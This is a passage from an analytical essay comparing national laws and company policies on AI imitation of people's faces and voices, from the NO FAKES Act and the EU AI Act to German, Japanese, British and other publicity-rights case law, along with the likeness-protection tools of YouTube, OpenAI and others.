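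It is harder to judge whether the EU or the United States is stricter. The EU is stricter on labels and image generators, but the United States would be stricter on consent if Congress passed the NO FAKES Act. Until then, any American strictness comes from the states, 35 of which recognised a right of publicity by 2020, according to *Explaining right of publicity* (Rijo, 2026). One strict state can change what companies do elsewhere, as California did with its car standards, and Tennessee already regulates the makers of cloning software.

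The targets of AI imitation mostly stay where they are, because a singer's fans and a teacher's pupils don't move. The exception is a model that anyone can download and run at home.

### Which parts of a service can differ by country

Whether a company applies one rule worldwide depends mostly on whether it can vary the part of its service that the rule concerns from country to country. Training a large model is expensive, so a company will rarely train separate models for Germany and Texas. If the musicians suing Suno win, and Suno has to stop its model from producing variants of named artists, it would probably retrain the one model it sells everywhere. Their claims rest on the right of publicity and on an Illinois law about biometric data, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media*, so US state law could change what a user in Warsaw gets.

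Watermarks are also hard to apply in only some countries, partly because the AI Act covers providers outside the EU if people use their systems' output inside it. A company in Texas can't know which of its pictures somebody will repost in Paris, so the safe course is to mark them all.

Companies usually enforce the consent rule with a filter, which is much easier to vary by country than a model. A filter is software that checks a user's request, any picture the user uploads, and the result. It can also check where the user is. In 2025, Google's instructions for its video model Veo allowed developers in the EU, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa to generate only adults, while developers elsewhere could generate people of any age. Running several filters adds costs for testing, staff and appeals, but far less than running several models.

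So the theory predicts that labelling rules will spread more easily than consent rules, which counts against the expectation that the Brussels Effect will export a right over one's face. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) made a similar prediction in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, before the AI Act passed. They expected both kinds of Brussels Effect for parts of the EU's AI rules, and thought these would outweigh any "Washington Effect" or "Beijing Effect".

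The prediction that companies will apply one rule worldwide seems to have been at least partly right. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid users everywhere to score people on their social behaviour, to predict crimes solely from personal traits or profiling, or to infer emotions at work and in education except for medical or safety reasons. These rules follow the prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act almost phrase by phrase. OpenAI changed its policies "to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws" on 29 January 2025, four days before the EU's prohibitions took effect. The company did not name the law, but the date and the wording leave little doubt that it meant the AI Act.

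That list includes OpenAI's rule on likeness, which bars using a person's likeness, including a photorealistic image or voice, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Article 5 had no such rule when OpenAI adopted its list. The consent requirement resembles the NO FAKES Act, and the part about authenticity resembles the AI Act's definition of a deepfake. A user who clearly labels a fake could argue that it confuses nobody. OpenAI's published rule is therefore looser than the NO FAKES bill, which OpenAI supports and under which a label is no defence.

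Later scholars have questioned whether "Brussels Effect" describes a single process. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates direct application of EU law abroad from voluntary adoption by companies, copying by legislatures and incorporation into international standards. Under this distinction, a company that watermarks every image because the Act may cover any of them is obeying the law rather than adopting the rule voluntarily.

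In a 2024 article, Marco Almada and Anca Radu warn of a "Brussels side effect", in which countries that use the AI Act as a template may import its shortcomings without the European values it was meant to promote. A European whose voice is cloned can rely on the AI Act's labelling rule, national personality rights and the GDPR. A company that applies only the AI Act worldwide would give people elsewhere the label without those other protections.

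### The copyright precedent

American companies have already spread a US rule abroad. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) shields a website from damages for its users' copyright infringement if the site names an agent to receive complaints, removes material quickly after a valid notice, and closes the accounts of repeat infringers. An uploader can answer with a counter-notice, and the site restores the material after ten to fourteen working days unless the complainant goes to court. A site can legally ignore these conditions, but it then loses the shield, and American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed.

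The Digital Millennium Copyright Act deals only with American copyright, yet the large platforms offer its takedown procedure to everybody. A photographer in Lagos can use it against an uploader in Jakarta. To object, the uploader must accept the jurisdiction of an American court. The two then settle their dispute under American rules or, more often, the uploader gives up.

Bradford's conditions partly explain why companies applied the American copyright complaint process worldwide. The companies were American, the damages were large, and one complaints system cost less to run than a separate one for each country. It also helped that almost every country protects copyright under the Berne Convention, so a pirated film is illegal nearly everywhere and worldwide removal rarely takes down anything legal. Europe's e-commerce directive of 2000 protected hosts that removed illegal content once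 they knew of it, but it did not prescribe a form for complaints, so companies could use the American one there too.

The platforms then went beyond the DMCA, which does not require them to filter uploads for copyrighted material. The media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion in March 2007. Later that year, YouTube introduced Content ID, which compares each upload with reference files from copyright owners and lets the owners block a match or earn money from it.

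This system makes mistakes, mostly by removing material that should have stayed up. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a sample of automated notices, most of them sent to Google's search engine, and found reason to doubt the validity of nearly 30 per cent (*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, 2016). Platforms rarely challenge a notice, because they lose little by wrongly removing a video.

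### How a replica safe harbour could spread

The NO FAKES Act has the same design as the DMCA. If Congress passed it, each large platform would need a queue for replica complaints, digital fingerprints of the clips it had removed, and staff to judge what counts as parody. Foreign performers could also complain. If a platform hid a clip only from American viewers, it might receive the same performer's complaint again under Danish law and a third time under India's two-hour rule. Removing the clip everywhere after the first complaint would be simpler.

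The comparison with copyright fails for content that is legal in some countries but not others. Suppose a British history channel uses a clone of a dead American actor's voice to read the actor's letters, without making clear that the actor never recorded them. The heirs might have a claim in the United States, but the video may be legal in Britain. Removing it worldwide would then take it from British viewers because of an American statute.

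Europe now also has its own rules for complaints, where platforms once relied on the American copyright form. The Digital Services Act prescribes how people report illegal content, and requires platforms to give reasons for removals and hear appeals. A platform that removed every replica worldwide would have to tell a French uploader why it had taken down a lawful clip. A breach of its terms of service would normally be an acceptable reason, but the uploader could still appeal. The most likely outcome is a mixture of one complaint form, American-style blocking of repeat uploads, and European rights of appeal for European users.

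Without waiting for Congress, YouTube has built a likeness detection tool (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*) that works much as the bill would require and in some ways does more. An adult with a YouTube channel submits a government identity document and a short video of their face. The system then scans each new upload once for that face, and the person can ask YouTube to remove any match that AI has made or altered. YouTube considers whether a video is parody or satire before removing it.

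Since August 2026 a person can also file a claim that blocks the video entirely. The uploader can dispute the claim on the grounds that the person consented, that the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, that AI did not make or alter it, or that the person does not appear in it. YouTube tells uploaders that labelling a video as AI-made does not allow them to use someone's likeness without permission. This is the NO FAKES rule, and YouTube already applies it on a service with users in most of the world.

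The tool grew out of copyright enforcement, and YouTube itself compares it with Content ID. But Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, notes that it offers no share of the revenue, so for now the person imitated can only block a fake or leave it up. On 4 December YouTube began to extend detection to singing voices. Diab (2026), in the company's own announcement, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, attributes the change to years of requests from artists, songwriters and label executives. On the same day YouTube began excluding fully AI-made tracks from subscription payouts.

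No statute required any of this, though YouTube may have been anticipating one. It endorsed the NO FAKES Act on 9 April 2025, the day it named the first creators to test the tool. This looks like Bradford's second stage, in which a company lobbies for a rule it already follows so that its rivals bear the cost too. YouTube has had matching software for nearly twenty years, while a smaller video site would have to buy or build it.

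The tool is also not quite worldwide. YouTube says it isn't available in some countries, but doesn't list them on its help page. The reason may be biometric privacy law, since the tool scans faces. Meta had that problem in 2024, when it tested face recognition against advertisements that misuse celebrities' pictures. It left out the EU, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Texas and Illinois until it had the regulators' approval, so strict privacy law delayed a protection against fakes in those places.

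### How Sora's rules changed

OpenAI changed its position on likeness twice in 2025, and no new statute explains either change. In March, when it added a new image generator to ChatGPT, it let users depict public figures unless those figures objected. OpenAI's head of model behaviour (posting as reservoirsamples) wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that staff should not decide who was important enough to protect, so anyone the model could depict would be able to opt out.

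Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, launched on 30 September 2025 with a stricter rule for living people. Users recorded their face and voice and chose who could use them. The rule did not cover the dead, and Michigan Public (2025) reported that users made fake footage of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X. It did not always protect living people either, and the actor Bryan Cranston appeared in videos he had never agreed to.

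Martin Luther King's estate soon objected to "disrespectful" videos, and in mid-October OpenAI stopped depictions of King. It said that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025). The families of the comedians Robin Williams and George Carlin had also complained, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025).

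On 20 October OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, the union SAG-AFTRA and the large talent agencies. The union said that OpenAI had apologised and would strengthen its safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. In the press release, reproduced in SAMDB's *Association of Talent Agents, United Talent Agency, Creative Artists Agency also Join*, OpenAI promised every individual the right to decide whether and how Sora could simulate them. The release described this as aligned with the NO FAKES Act, which is still only a bill. OpenAI also promised to respond "expeditiously" to complaints, the word the DMCA uses.

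In December 2025 Disney licensed more than 200 of its characters for use in Sora, but the agreement excluded actors' faces and voices.

By March 2026, Sora required users who uploaded a picture of somebody to declare that the person had consented, put visible and invisible marks on videos, and blocked prompts meant to imitate living artists, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. These were OpenAI's own descriptions, without outside testing. OpenAI then closed Sora, which has been unavailable since 26 April 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, attributes the closure to the computing power Sora used, and the complaints seem to have had little to do with it. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported in October that OpenAI was in talks to pass Sora to a start-up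 that makes film tools.

The rules still in force are those in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes checks on the prompt, any uploaded picture and the finished image, and does not distinguish between countries. When OpenAI tested these checks with prompts written to break its rules, about 1.1 per cent still produced a forbidden image. The figure was 1.6 per cent in the mixed category that includes fabricated or compromising depictions of real people.

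### The other companies

The table lists six other companies' rules and what prompted them. Policies change often, so it gives the year for rules that date from a specific one.

| Company | Rule on imitating real people | Worldwide? | Main prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (generators) | No deceptive impersonation of anyone, living or dead, without disclosure (2024) | Policy yes; settings for generating people differed by region in 2025 | No single event |
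| Meta | User-made chatbots may parody celebrities but not impersonate them (2025) | Yes | Press reports |
| ByteDance | Stronger safeguards promised for its video model Seedance 2.0 (2026) | Unclear; the model was then available mainly in China | Legal threat from Disney, public anger |
| xAI | No breach of the right of publicity, no pornographic likenesses (2025) | Policy yes; practice has varied | Regulators and public anger, for the tighter limits of 2026 |
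| Anthropic | No impersonation; its Claude models mainly produce text and code | Yes | No known incident |
| ElevenLabs | Consent needed to clone a voice; leading politicians' voices blocked | Yes | A fake Joe Biden phone call in January 2024, for the block on politicians |

Google's rule is the most like the French offence, because both excuse imitation that is disclosed. xAI's rules include the right of publicity, an American legal concept, even for users in countries that have no such right. xAI already banned pornographic likenesses when Grok users made them in large numbers around the start of 2026, so a worldwide policy is weak evidence of how people behave.

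ByteDance is the hardest case to explain if the strictest local statute drives a company's conduct. China's Civil Code had forbidden forged portraits since 2021. In February 2026, ByteDance promised better safeguards for a service that few people outside China could yet use, after a realistic clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt spread abroad and Disney threatened to sue. Days earlier, it had suspended another function after a Chinese blogger showed that the function could produce his voice from a photograph of his face. By July, TikTok, which ByteDance created, was testing its own likeness detection (Priyadarshini, 2026, *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool*).

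Meta's rules have not made its staff cautious. In August 2025 Reuters found flirtatious chatbots on Meta's services that imitated Taylor Swift and other stars. A Meta employee had made some of them, and Meta deleted about a dozen shortly before the story appeared. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, promoted its Muse agent with an AI-made clip of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a furry costume. The clip carried no clear disclosure, according to gen-ai.news' *Not even Sam Altman is safe from AI deepfakes on Instagram* (2026).

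Voice cloning had the weakest checks. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, examined six cloning products in early 2025. Four of them, including ElevenLabs, let a user clone a voice from a recording after little more than ticking a box to confirm the right to do so. That could let someone clone a former partner's voice from an old voicemail. The other two had stronger checks, such as requiring the speaker to read out a statement of consent. ElevenLabs asked for a live reading only for its higher-quality clones.

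### Whose complaints count

These episodes suggest an objection to this route, which is that companies may be responding to whoever can embarrass or sue them, usually an American celebrity, estate or studio. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI restricted videos of Michael Jackson and King only after an outcry from estates and an actors' union. PC Gamer asked who gets protection from "synthetic resurrection" and who doesn't. Bhosle and the Japanese voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda each had to go to court. YouTube built its tool with the talent agency CAA, whose clients tried it first.

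If that is right, the rule that spreads is whatever Hollywood and the record companies want, and a Danish or Cypriot statute hardly affects it. Companies could also easily withdraw the rule. A company that changed its policy in two weeks because of bad publicity can change it back when the publicity stops, and Sora's consent rules disappeared with the product.

One reply is that companies fear celebrities because of the law. In 1982 Georgia's highest court, in a case about plastic busts of Martin Luther King, held that the right of publicity survives death. King's estate, which complained to OpenAI, therefore had one of the best-established claims in the country. But in 2002 an American appeals court rejected a claim by the trustees of Princess Diana's memorial fund against a company that sold Diana dolls and plates. The court applied English law, which gives the dead no such right. OpenAI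 did not distinguish between the two cases in its statement about families. The law gave some estates the power to complain effectively, and the company then wrote a rule that also covered the others.

Protections built for famous people have also reached others. YouTube announced its work with the talent agency CAA in December 2024, and PPC Land reported in May 2026 that YouTube's likeness-detection tool covered every creator aged 18 or over. That expansion took seventeen months, less time than the NO FAKES Act has spent in Congress. A schoolteacher whose pupils clone her voice can now open a channel, submit her ID and enrol her face.

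She would still have trouble if the pupils posted only the sound of her voice, because she would have to find the clip herself and file a privacy complaint. YouTube added voice matching in September, but *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) describes it as an extra layer that makes the matching more accurate. The December tool is for singers, and a record company's singer can leave the search to YouTube.

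## The case that national differences will last

YouTube can offer the same complaint form to singers in Kuala Lumpur and Nashville, but if the form fails and they go to court, each depends on local law. Local laws on the use of faces and names have stayed different for more than a century. Photography and mass advertising gave every industrial country a problem much like AI cloning, because they let anyone copy a stranger's face and use it to sell things. Nearly all of these countries eventually gave famous people some protection, but they still disagree about whether people can sell that protection, how long it lasts after death, whether it covers people who aren't famous, and when free speech overrides it.

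### From flour advertisements to trading cards

In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, a teenager whose portrait a flour company had printed on some 25,000 advertisements without asking her. The ruling caused an outcry, and within a year the state legislature banned the use of a living person's name or picture in advertising without written consent. Georgia's judges recognised a similar right in 1905 without a statute. Lawyers called it a right of privacy, although Roberson's complaint was about the use of her picture, not spying.

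The phrase "right of publicity" came fifty years later, in the Second Circuit's *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.* (1953). Two companies disputed who could put baseball players on the cards they sold with chewing gum. The federal appeals court said that a player had a right in the publicity value of his photograph, separate from privacy, and could grant it exclusively.

*The Right of Publicity's Intellectual Property Turn* (Rothman 2019) disputes the usual textbook account, in which this case created a new right for celebrities. No player was a party to the case. The players had given permission to both companies, so a transferable right helped the plaintiff company at their expense. Privacy law already gave famous people injunctions and damages when advertisers used their identities. It did not let them transfer the right, which Rothman considers an advantage because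 a company could not take over a person's identity for good. In her account, the real change came with the Supreme Court's 1977 *Zacchini* decision, which let a human cannonball sue a television station that had broadcast his whole act. After that, judges increasingly treated identity like a copyright or a patent.

According to Rothman, the older privacy right is mostly consistent across more than forty US states, but the right of publicity varies dramatically in whom it covers, what infringes it and which uses are exempt. These differences can decide whether a celebrity's heirs have any right at all. After Marilyn Monroe died in 1962, her estate told the tax authorities that she had been a resident of New York, which had no right of publicity after death. Her successors later tried to claim the right that California gives to heirs, but in 2012 a federal appeals court held them to the estate's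 earlier claim that she had lived in New York.

Critics have long wanted a single US standard, according to MTSU, a Tennessee university with a centre on free speech. After seventy years the country still has none, despite a shared language, a common Supreme Court and one dominant film industry. Countries that share none of these have less reason to converge.

### Germany, France and the price of a dead star

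German law on images also began with a scandal. In 1898 two photographers broke into the room where Otto von Bismarck lay dead and took his picture. The courts could stop them only because they had trespassed, and a statute on images followed in 1907. In 1910 Count Zeppelin, the airship builder, prevented a company from registering his name and portrait as a trade mark. Beverley-Smith, Ohly and Lucas-Schloetter (2009), in *German law*, describe German judges as sympathetic in such cases and English judges as ambivalent.

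The central modern decision is the *Marlene Dietrich Case* (1999), from Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH). Dietrich died in 1992, and a producer put on a musical about her the following year. The producer's company let Fiat sell a special "Marlene" edition of a small Lancia, printed an advertisement for a "Marlene Look" in cosmetics, and had her picture put on mugs, watches and telephone cards. Dietrich's daughter, her only heir, demanded compensation. The producer argued that the personality right protects only a person's dignity, so a dead woman could suffer no financial loss.

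The court split the right into two parts. One protects dignity and belongs to the person alone, so nobody can sell, renounce or inherit it. The other protects the commercial value of a name, face or voice and passes to the heirs, who can claim damages however slight the intrusion. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, anyone could exploit the value that the dead person's own achievements had created. The judges took seriously the objection that this would encourage trade in personalities, but answered that a weak right does nothing to prevent unwanted trade. They cited firm names and trade marks as precedents for a personal right becoming saleable, since German courts had once treated both as part of the owner's personality.

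The heirs' share of the right has limits that would be unusual in the United States. Heirs may not use it against the dead person's presumed wishes, and if the heirs and the close relatives are different people, an advertiser needs consent from both. The BGH also suggested that commercial protection should end when the protection of dignity does, with the ten years in the 1907 statute as a guide. In a later case, about a website advertising an exhibition on the actor Klaus Kinski, it set the limit at ten years and refused his heirs compensation after weighing their claim against other interests, according to IRIS, a newsletter on European media law. Dietrich's commercial protection ended in 2002, while a film star who died in California on the same day is protected until 2062.

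French judges protected people's images before German judges did. In 1858 a Paris court ordered the seizure of drawings of the actress Rachel on her deathbed. Parliament added a right to private life to the Civil Code only in 1970. French courts now enforce contracts for the commercial use of a person's face, but under French law Marlene Dietrich's daughter would not have inherited the right to sell her mother's image.

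### Britain, Japan and a register in Guernsey

English judges refused more than once to create a general right against imitation. In 1959 the actor Alastair Sim failed to get a pre-trial injunction against a Heinz commercial in which another actor imitated his voice. In 1988 an American appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue Ford over a sound-alike, and the Hamburg decision on the dead comedian followed in 1989. In 2000 the law firm Osborne Clarke warned British clients, in *Marlene Dietrich's daughter recovers damages for Toshiba ad use*, that Dietrich's heir could win damages in Germany that no one's estate could win in Britain.

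Eddie Irvine, a Formula One driver, got around the gap in 2002 by winning a passing-off claim against the radio station Talksport. The station had sent out a brochure with a photograph altered to show him holding a portable radio marked "Talk Radio" instead of a mobile phone. The image resembled a deepfake advertisement, and Irvine won because it gave advertisers the false impression that he endorsed the station. The Court of Appeal raised his damages from £2,000 to £25,000, the least he would have charged for an endorsement.

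Rihanna sued the clothes chain Topshop over a T-shirt that carried her picture. Topshop had a licence from the photographer, but she won in 2013 and again on appeal in 2015. Her win depended on narrow facts. She had worked with Topshop before, and the picture looked like official publicity for one of her videos, so many buyers would think she had approved the shirt. One of the appeal judges thought the case was close to the borderline. She would probably have lost if the shirt had carried a clear notice that she had not endorsed it.

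Eggers explains on Verfassungsblog that British law has traditionally regarded pictures as information, which the public may have an interest in seeing. But after 2004, English judges created a claim for misuse of private information under the European Convention on Human Rights. That claim protects private moments, such as a celebrity leaving a clinic, and gives little help to someone when a stranger fabricates an image of them.

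Japan borrowed the American idea of a publicity right and changed it. In 1976 a Tokyo court awarded the British child actor Mark Lester damages from a film company that had let his scenes appear in a chocolate commercial. The judges did not use the term "publicity right", but Monolith Law Office, a Tokyo law firm, considers the interest they protected a similar concept. Lower courts later adopted the American term but disagreed about the right's limits until the Supreme Court settled the test in 2012.

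That case concerned Pink Lady, a singing duo who were a national craze in the late 1970s. A women's magazine printed fourteen old photographs of them beside an article on losing weight with their dance moves. The court held, in the translation published by WIPO, that a person's name or portrait symbolises their personality and that the publicity right therefore derives from the personality right. Using a portrait is unlawful only if the "sole purpose" is to exploit its power to attract customers. Typical violations are selling the picture as a product in itself, putting it on merchandise, and using it in an advertisement. The singers lost because the photographs supported the article and were small, black and white, and on only three of about two hundred pages.

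Justice Kanetsuki explained in a separate opinion that the test had to be narrow because almost all publishing is commercial and a famous face always helps to sell a magazine, so a broad test would give celebrities control over news about themselves. Parliament had also never written the right into a statute. For the same reason, the court had refused in 2004 to let racehorse owners control their horses' names, which lower courts had treated as a form of publicity right. According to Atsumi & Sakai's *Right of Publicity*, a guide from about 2011, Japanese law at that time did not recognise publicity rights after death.

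Guernsey tried the opposite approach. Since December 2012 the Channel Island has kept a public register of image rights, where a person can register a "personality" much like a trade mark. An entry lasts ten years and can be renewed indefinitely, and the owner can sell the right or leave it to heirs. People who died within the previous century can be registered too. The register has stayed small, and no larger country has copied it. Agents might have filled it with clients, and other governments might have followed, if countries had lacked a clear, tradeable right. An entry binds people only in Guernsey, so it doesn't help a footballer whose face appears on a pirate T-shirt in Manchester.

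### What the countries agreed on, and how long it took

All five countries now let a famous person stop an advertiser from using their face without consent, at least where the public would think the person had agreed. They established this protection in different ways, New York in 1903, Germany in 1907, Japan in 1976 and England in 2002. If replica law follows this pattern, countries will soon agree on fake celebrity endorsements, because the older rights already cover them, but will take decades to agree on the rest.

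The least visible disagreement is over whether people can sell the rights to their likeness. American, German and French lawyers all draft contracts for the use of a person's face, and the contracts look similar. The differences appear when someone wants to end one. Tennessee would uphold an outright sale. In Germany, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) left open in 1999 whether the commercial part of the personality right can be transferred between living people, and Eggers reports on Verfassungsblog that the court has still not ruled definitively.

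Ordinary people can rely on the German and French rights but seldom on the English or Japanese ones, and American law protects them unevenly. Many states let anyone sue, but Rothman argues that treating the right as intellectual property has sometimes left ordinary people without a remedy. Treating it this way also led judges to understand privacy more narrowly, which made it harder for people whose pictures were never secret to complain.

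The limits that free speech sets are the least settled, even within one country. In 2001 California's Supreme Court held that an artist infringed the right of publicity by selling T-shirts with his charcoal portraits of the Three Stooges, a comedy act. MTSU quotes the court's finding that the artist's skill was "manifestly subordinated" to producing a conventional portrait for profit. Rothman notes that other American courts have allowed claims over a comic book, a video game and a presidential campaign advertisement. Yet in 2018 a California appeals court threw out Olivia de Havilland's claim against a television drama in which an actress played her. A writer may publish a biography without the subject's consent, and judges have struggled to explain why a programmer or a cartoonist should have less freedom.

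### Old rights and cloned voices

Courts have mainly treated AI cloning as a new way to break existing rules. The Beijing Internet Court did so in 2024 in the case of Yin, a voice actor who found a platform selling an AI version of her voice. CIPLawyer's *China’s first AI-generated voice infringement case upheld* (2024) reports that she sued the platform's operator and four other companies. Yin had recorded audio for a media company, which owned the copyright in the recordings and passed them on to a software developer. The court held that a person's right in their voice extends to an AI version if people can identify the speaker, and that owning a recording does not include the right to clone the speaker's voice. It awarded her 250,000 yuan, and nobody appealed.

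A federal court in New York considered nearly the same facts a year later. Two voice actors had made recordings for clients they found online, then heard their own voices in an AI product sold by the company Lovo. In July 2025 the judge dismissed most of their copyright and trade mark claims but allowed their claims under the state's advertising statute to proceed. The Chinese ruling applies a code from 2021, and the New York one applies a law that legislators wrote in response to Abigail Roberson's case against the flour company. Neither Yin nor the two Americans were stars, so in these places the older rights already protect at least some working performers.

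Indian courts have issued the most orders and gone furthest in favour of celebrities. In September 2023 the Delhi High Court barred websites and unnamed people from using the actor Anil Kapoor's name, face, voice and catchphrase "jhakaas", with AI or otherwise. Similar orders for other film stars followed. Most are interim orders, which judges often make before the defendants have appeared.

The same Delhi court has been more careful when someone contests a claim. In 2023 it refused to stop a company from issuing digital cards with cricketers' names and pictures, partly because the information was public and free speech protected its use. In 2024 it gave the actor Jackie Shroff an order against several sellers but declined to block a YouTuber's comic edit of an interview with Shroff without hearing the YouTuber first. It also held in 2023 that the film star Sushant Singh Rajput's publicity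 rights had ended with his death, so his father could not use them against a film about Rajput. In California, an heir would have inherited those rights but probably could not have used them against a feature film.

The Berlin ruling for Manfred Lehmann, the German voice of Bruce Willis, builds directly on the Dietrich case. LG Berlin II cited that judgment for the principle that a voice can have commercial value and that only its owner may decide how that value is used. The judges derived the licence fee from this principle, and it is due whether or not the person would ever have agreed to a licence. A booking agent testified that Lehmann is Germany's most sought-after advertising voice and that fees for a video start at about €1,800. The judges did not decide whether a work of art could ever use a clone that seems to make real statements. They also distinguished a 2006 decision in which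 the Federal Court of Justice let a car-hire firm use a politician's photograph in a satirical advertisement, because the firm was mocking the politician, while the YouTuber in Lehmann's case was using his voice to mock somebody else.

The Tokyo ruling of September 2026 is weaker than the headlines suggested, because Kenjiro Tsuda lost. TikTok had already deleted the videos and no longer held them on its servers, so there was nothing left to remove (Amber V, 2026, *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda’s lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed*). Yamaguchi's report for the Associated Press suggests that the judge also found that the account had infringed Tsuda's rights, but The Tokyo Ticker's newsletter *Your voice is not a genre* (2026), which relies on the trade site Music Business Worldwide, reports that the court did not decide this. If the newsletter is right, the judge stated the rule that a voice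 is treated like a portrait but did not apply it to Tsuda's videos, so a later court could more easily depart from it.

The rule will probably survive anyway, because the government had already reached the same view. In August a panel under the justice ministry concluded that the law should protect voices as it does portraits, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Panel OKs Protection of Right of Voice*, and the ministry wants lawyers and companies to use the report as a guideline. The Tokyo Ticker reports that the economy ministry is considering whether to mention voices explicitly in the unfair competition statute. Both steps extend the right defined in the Pink Lady judgment without turning it into American-style property.

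Two newer disputes concern the model rather than its output. Jason Isbell's class action against Suno relies on the publicity laws of more than a dozen states. According to The Tokyo Ticker, Suno argues that the user writes the prompt, that its software replaces artists' names with genre descriptions, and that nobody owns a style. The judge has not ruled on any of this. The 25 November order denied Suno's motion because the musicians had filed a new complaint the day before, so Suno can make the same arguments again.

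In Germany Matti Klemm, who dubs Jason Momoa, says he will sue Netflix for training AI systems on his recordings without his knowledge. medianet's *Deutsche Stimme von Jason Momoa will wegen KI-Training Netflix klagen* (2026) reports that he relies on his personality right, copyright and data protection law. Netflix replies that it acts lawfully and points to its agreement with the German actors' union, which requires a performer's separate, express consent before it uses a replica of their voice. The agreement may not help Netflix if the complaint is about training, since a company can train on a voice without releasing a replica. If an American judge found against Suno and a German judge found against Netflix, the first ruling would be about selling an identity and the second about a person's control over recordings of themselves.

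### Dignity and liberty

The legal historian James Whitman gave the best-known explanation for such differences in "The Two Western Cultures of Privacy" (2004). He argued that continental Europeans understand privacy as dignity, meaning control over how one appears to others, and see the press as the main threat to it, while Americans understand privacy as liberty, above all freedom from the state in one's own home. He traced the European view to the honour of the old aristocracy, which French and German law gradually extended to everyone.

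One of Whitman's examples resembles a dispute over digital replicas. In the 1860s the elderly novelist Alexandre Dumas posed for photographs with the actress Adah Isaacs Menken, some of them in a state of undress, and the photographer began to sell them. Dumas admitted that he had agreed to something of the kind. The Paris court still ruled for him, reasoning that people who momentarily forget their dignity must be able to withdraw their consent if they pay for it. A Tennessee judge would look at the terms of the contract. If Whitman is right, French courts will for a long time be more forgiving than American ones toward actors who sign away their digital replicas at twenty, regardless of the statutes.

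The history of image rights supports him only in part. England shares much of the American attachment to a free press but rejected the right of publicity that Americans invented, so a commitment to liberty alone does not predict the law. In Germany, the Dietrich judges accepted that personalities are used commercially and gave her heirs a share of the proceeds. German law also tolerated a mocking advertisement that some American states might have treated as an infringement. Rothman's research is even harder to reconcile with a theory of deep cultural difference, because she finds that the American right began as a personal right that nobody could transfer and changed only in the second half of the twentieth century.

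A simpler explanation is precedent. Judges deciding a case about a cloned voice look to the closest case in their own country's law, which is Dietrich in Germany, Pink Lady in Japan and Irvine in England. This is enough to keep the results different even if German and Japanese people feel much the same about being cloned. If precedent is the cause, the differences are easier to remove than Whitman's account implies, since a parliament that sees a gap can replace a line of cases with a single statute.

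### The First Amendment

American free-speech law is the one obstacle that no ordinary statute can remove. Courts apply "strict scrutiny" to laws that target speech for its content, so the government must show that such a law serves a compelling interest and is no broader than necessary. Rules on advertising face an easier test. This helps explain why the right of publicity developed safely in disputes over the marketing of flour and chewing gum, and why the NO FAKES Act, which covers films, songs and online videos, faces more difficulty.

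In 2024 California banned deceptive AI content about candidates around elections. The maker of a parody advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris sued, and a federal judge blocked the law within weeks and struck it down on free speech grounds in August 2025. The judge accepted that deepfakes can do harm but thought the answer to false political speech was usually more speech. The NO FAKES Act has a better chance in court because it covers only imitations made without the person's consent and exempts parody, but a judge would have to decide what counts as parody in each case.

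Ted Cruz raised this kind of objection on the Senate floor in September. The American Civil Liberties Union argues that the bill would burden legitimate speech about public figures. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, focuses on the platforms. They would risk large damages for leaving a replica up and nothing for taking down a lawful one, so it expects them to build filters that cannot distinguish satire from fraud. Experience with copyright takedown notices gives that prediction some support.

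Industry's objections have been more negotiable than those of civil-liberties groups. In April 2024 a lawyer for the Motion Picture Association, which represents Hollywood studios, told a Senate subcommittee that legislating on replicas meant regulating the content of speech. He warned that the law must not stop films like *Forrest Gump*, which put its fictional hero into footage of real presidents. By July the association supported the bill, whose exceptions now covered such films. The civil-liberties groups have less to gain from an exception for studios, because they speak for people who have no lawyer to tell them whether they qualify.

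European law also protects speech, but courts weigh it in each case against the rights of the person depicted, and neither has a large advantage at the outset. LG Berlin II described this weighing and found for Lehmann because the YouTuber could still mock the government in another voice. That reasoning would be unusual in the United States, where courts generally let speakers choose how to make their point. On labelled fakes, however, the American bill restricts speech more than the French offence does, which may be one reason the bill has attracted so much opposition.

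### Whether the two models are moving closer

The main reply is that Europe has begun to adopt the American idea of a publicity right that people can trade. Eggers argues on Verfassungsblog that Denmark is turning the right to one's voice and image from a defensive right that can't be transferred into one that can be traded, and she thinks the change makes sense for performers. A photograph shows a real moment of someone's life, whereas a deepfake uses only the body's outer form, a "shell" that is easier to separate from the person. A right that people can license also gives judges a market price for calculating damages. The Kluwer Copyright Blog describes the Cypriot law as in effect a publicity right.

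Hugenholtz opposes a property right in a person's likeness because people do not create their own faces, so there is no achievement to reward. The judges in the Dietrich case thought that fame usually comes from achievement in sport or the arts, which partly answers this objection. Their reasoning applies to Dietrich but not to a schoolteacher, which suggests two rights: a tradeable one for performers and a personal one for everybody. The Danish draft is already close to this.

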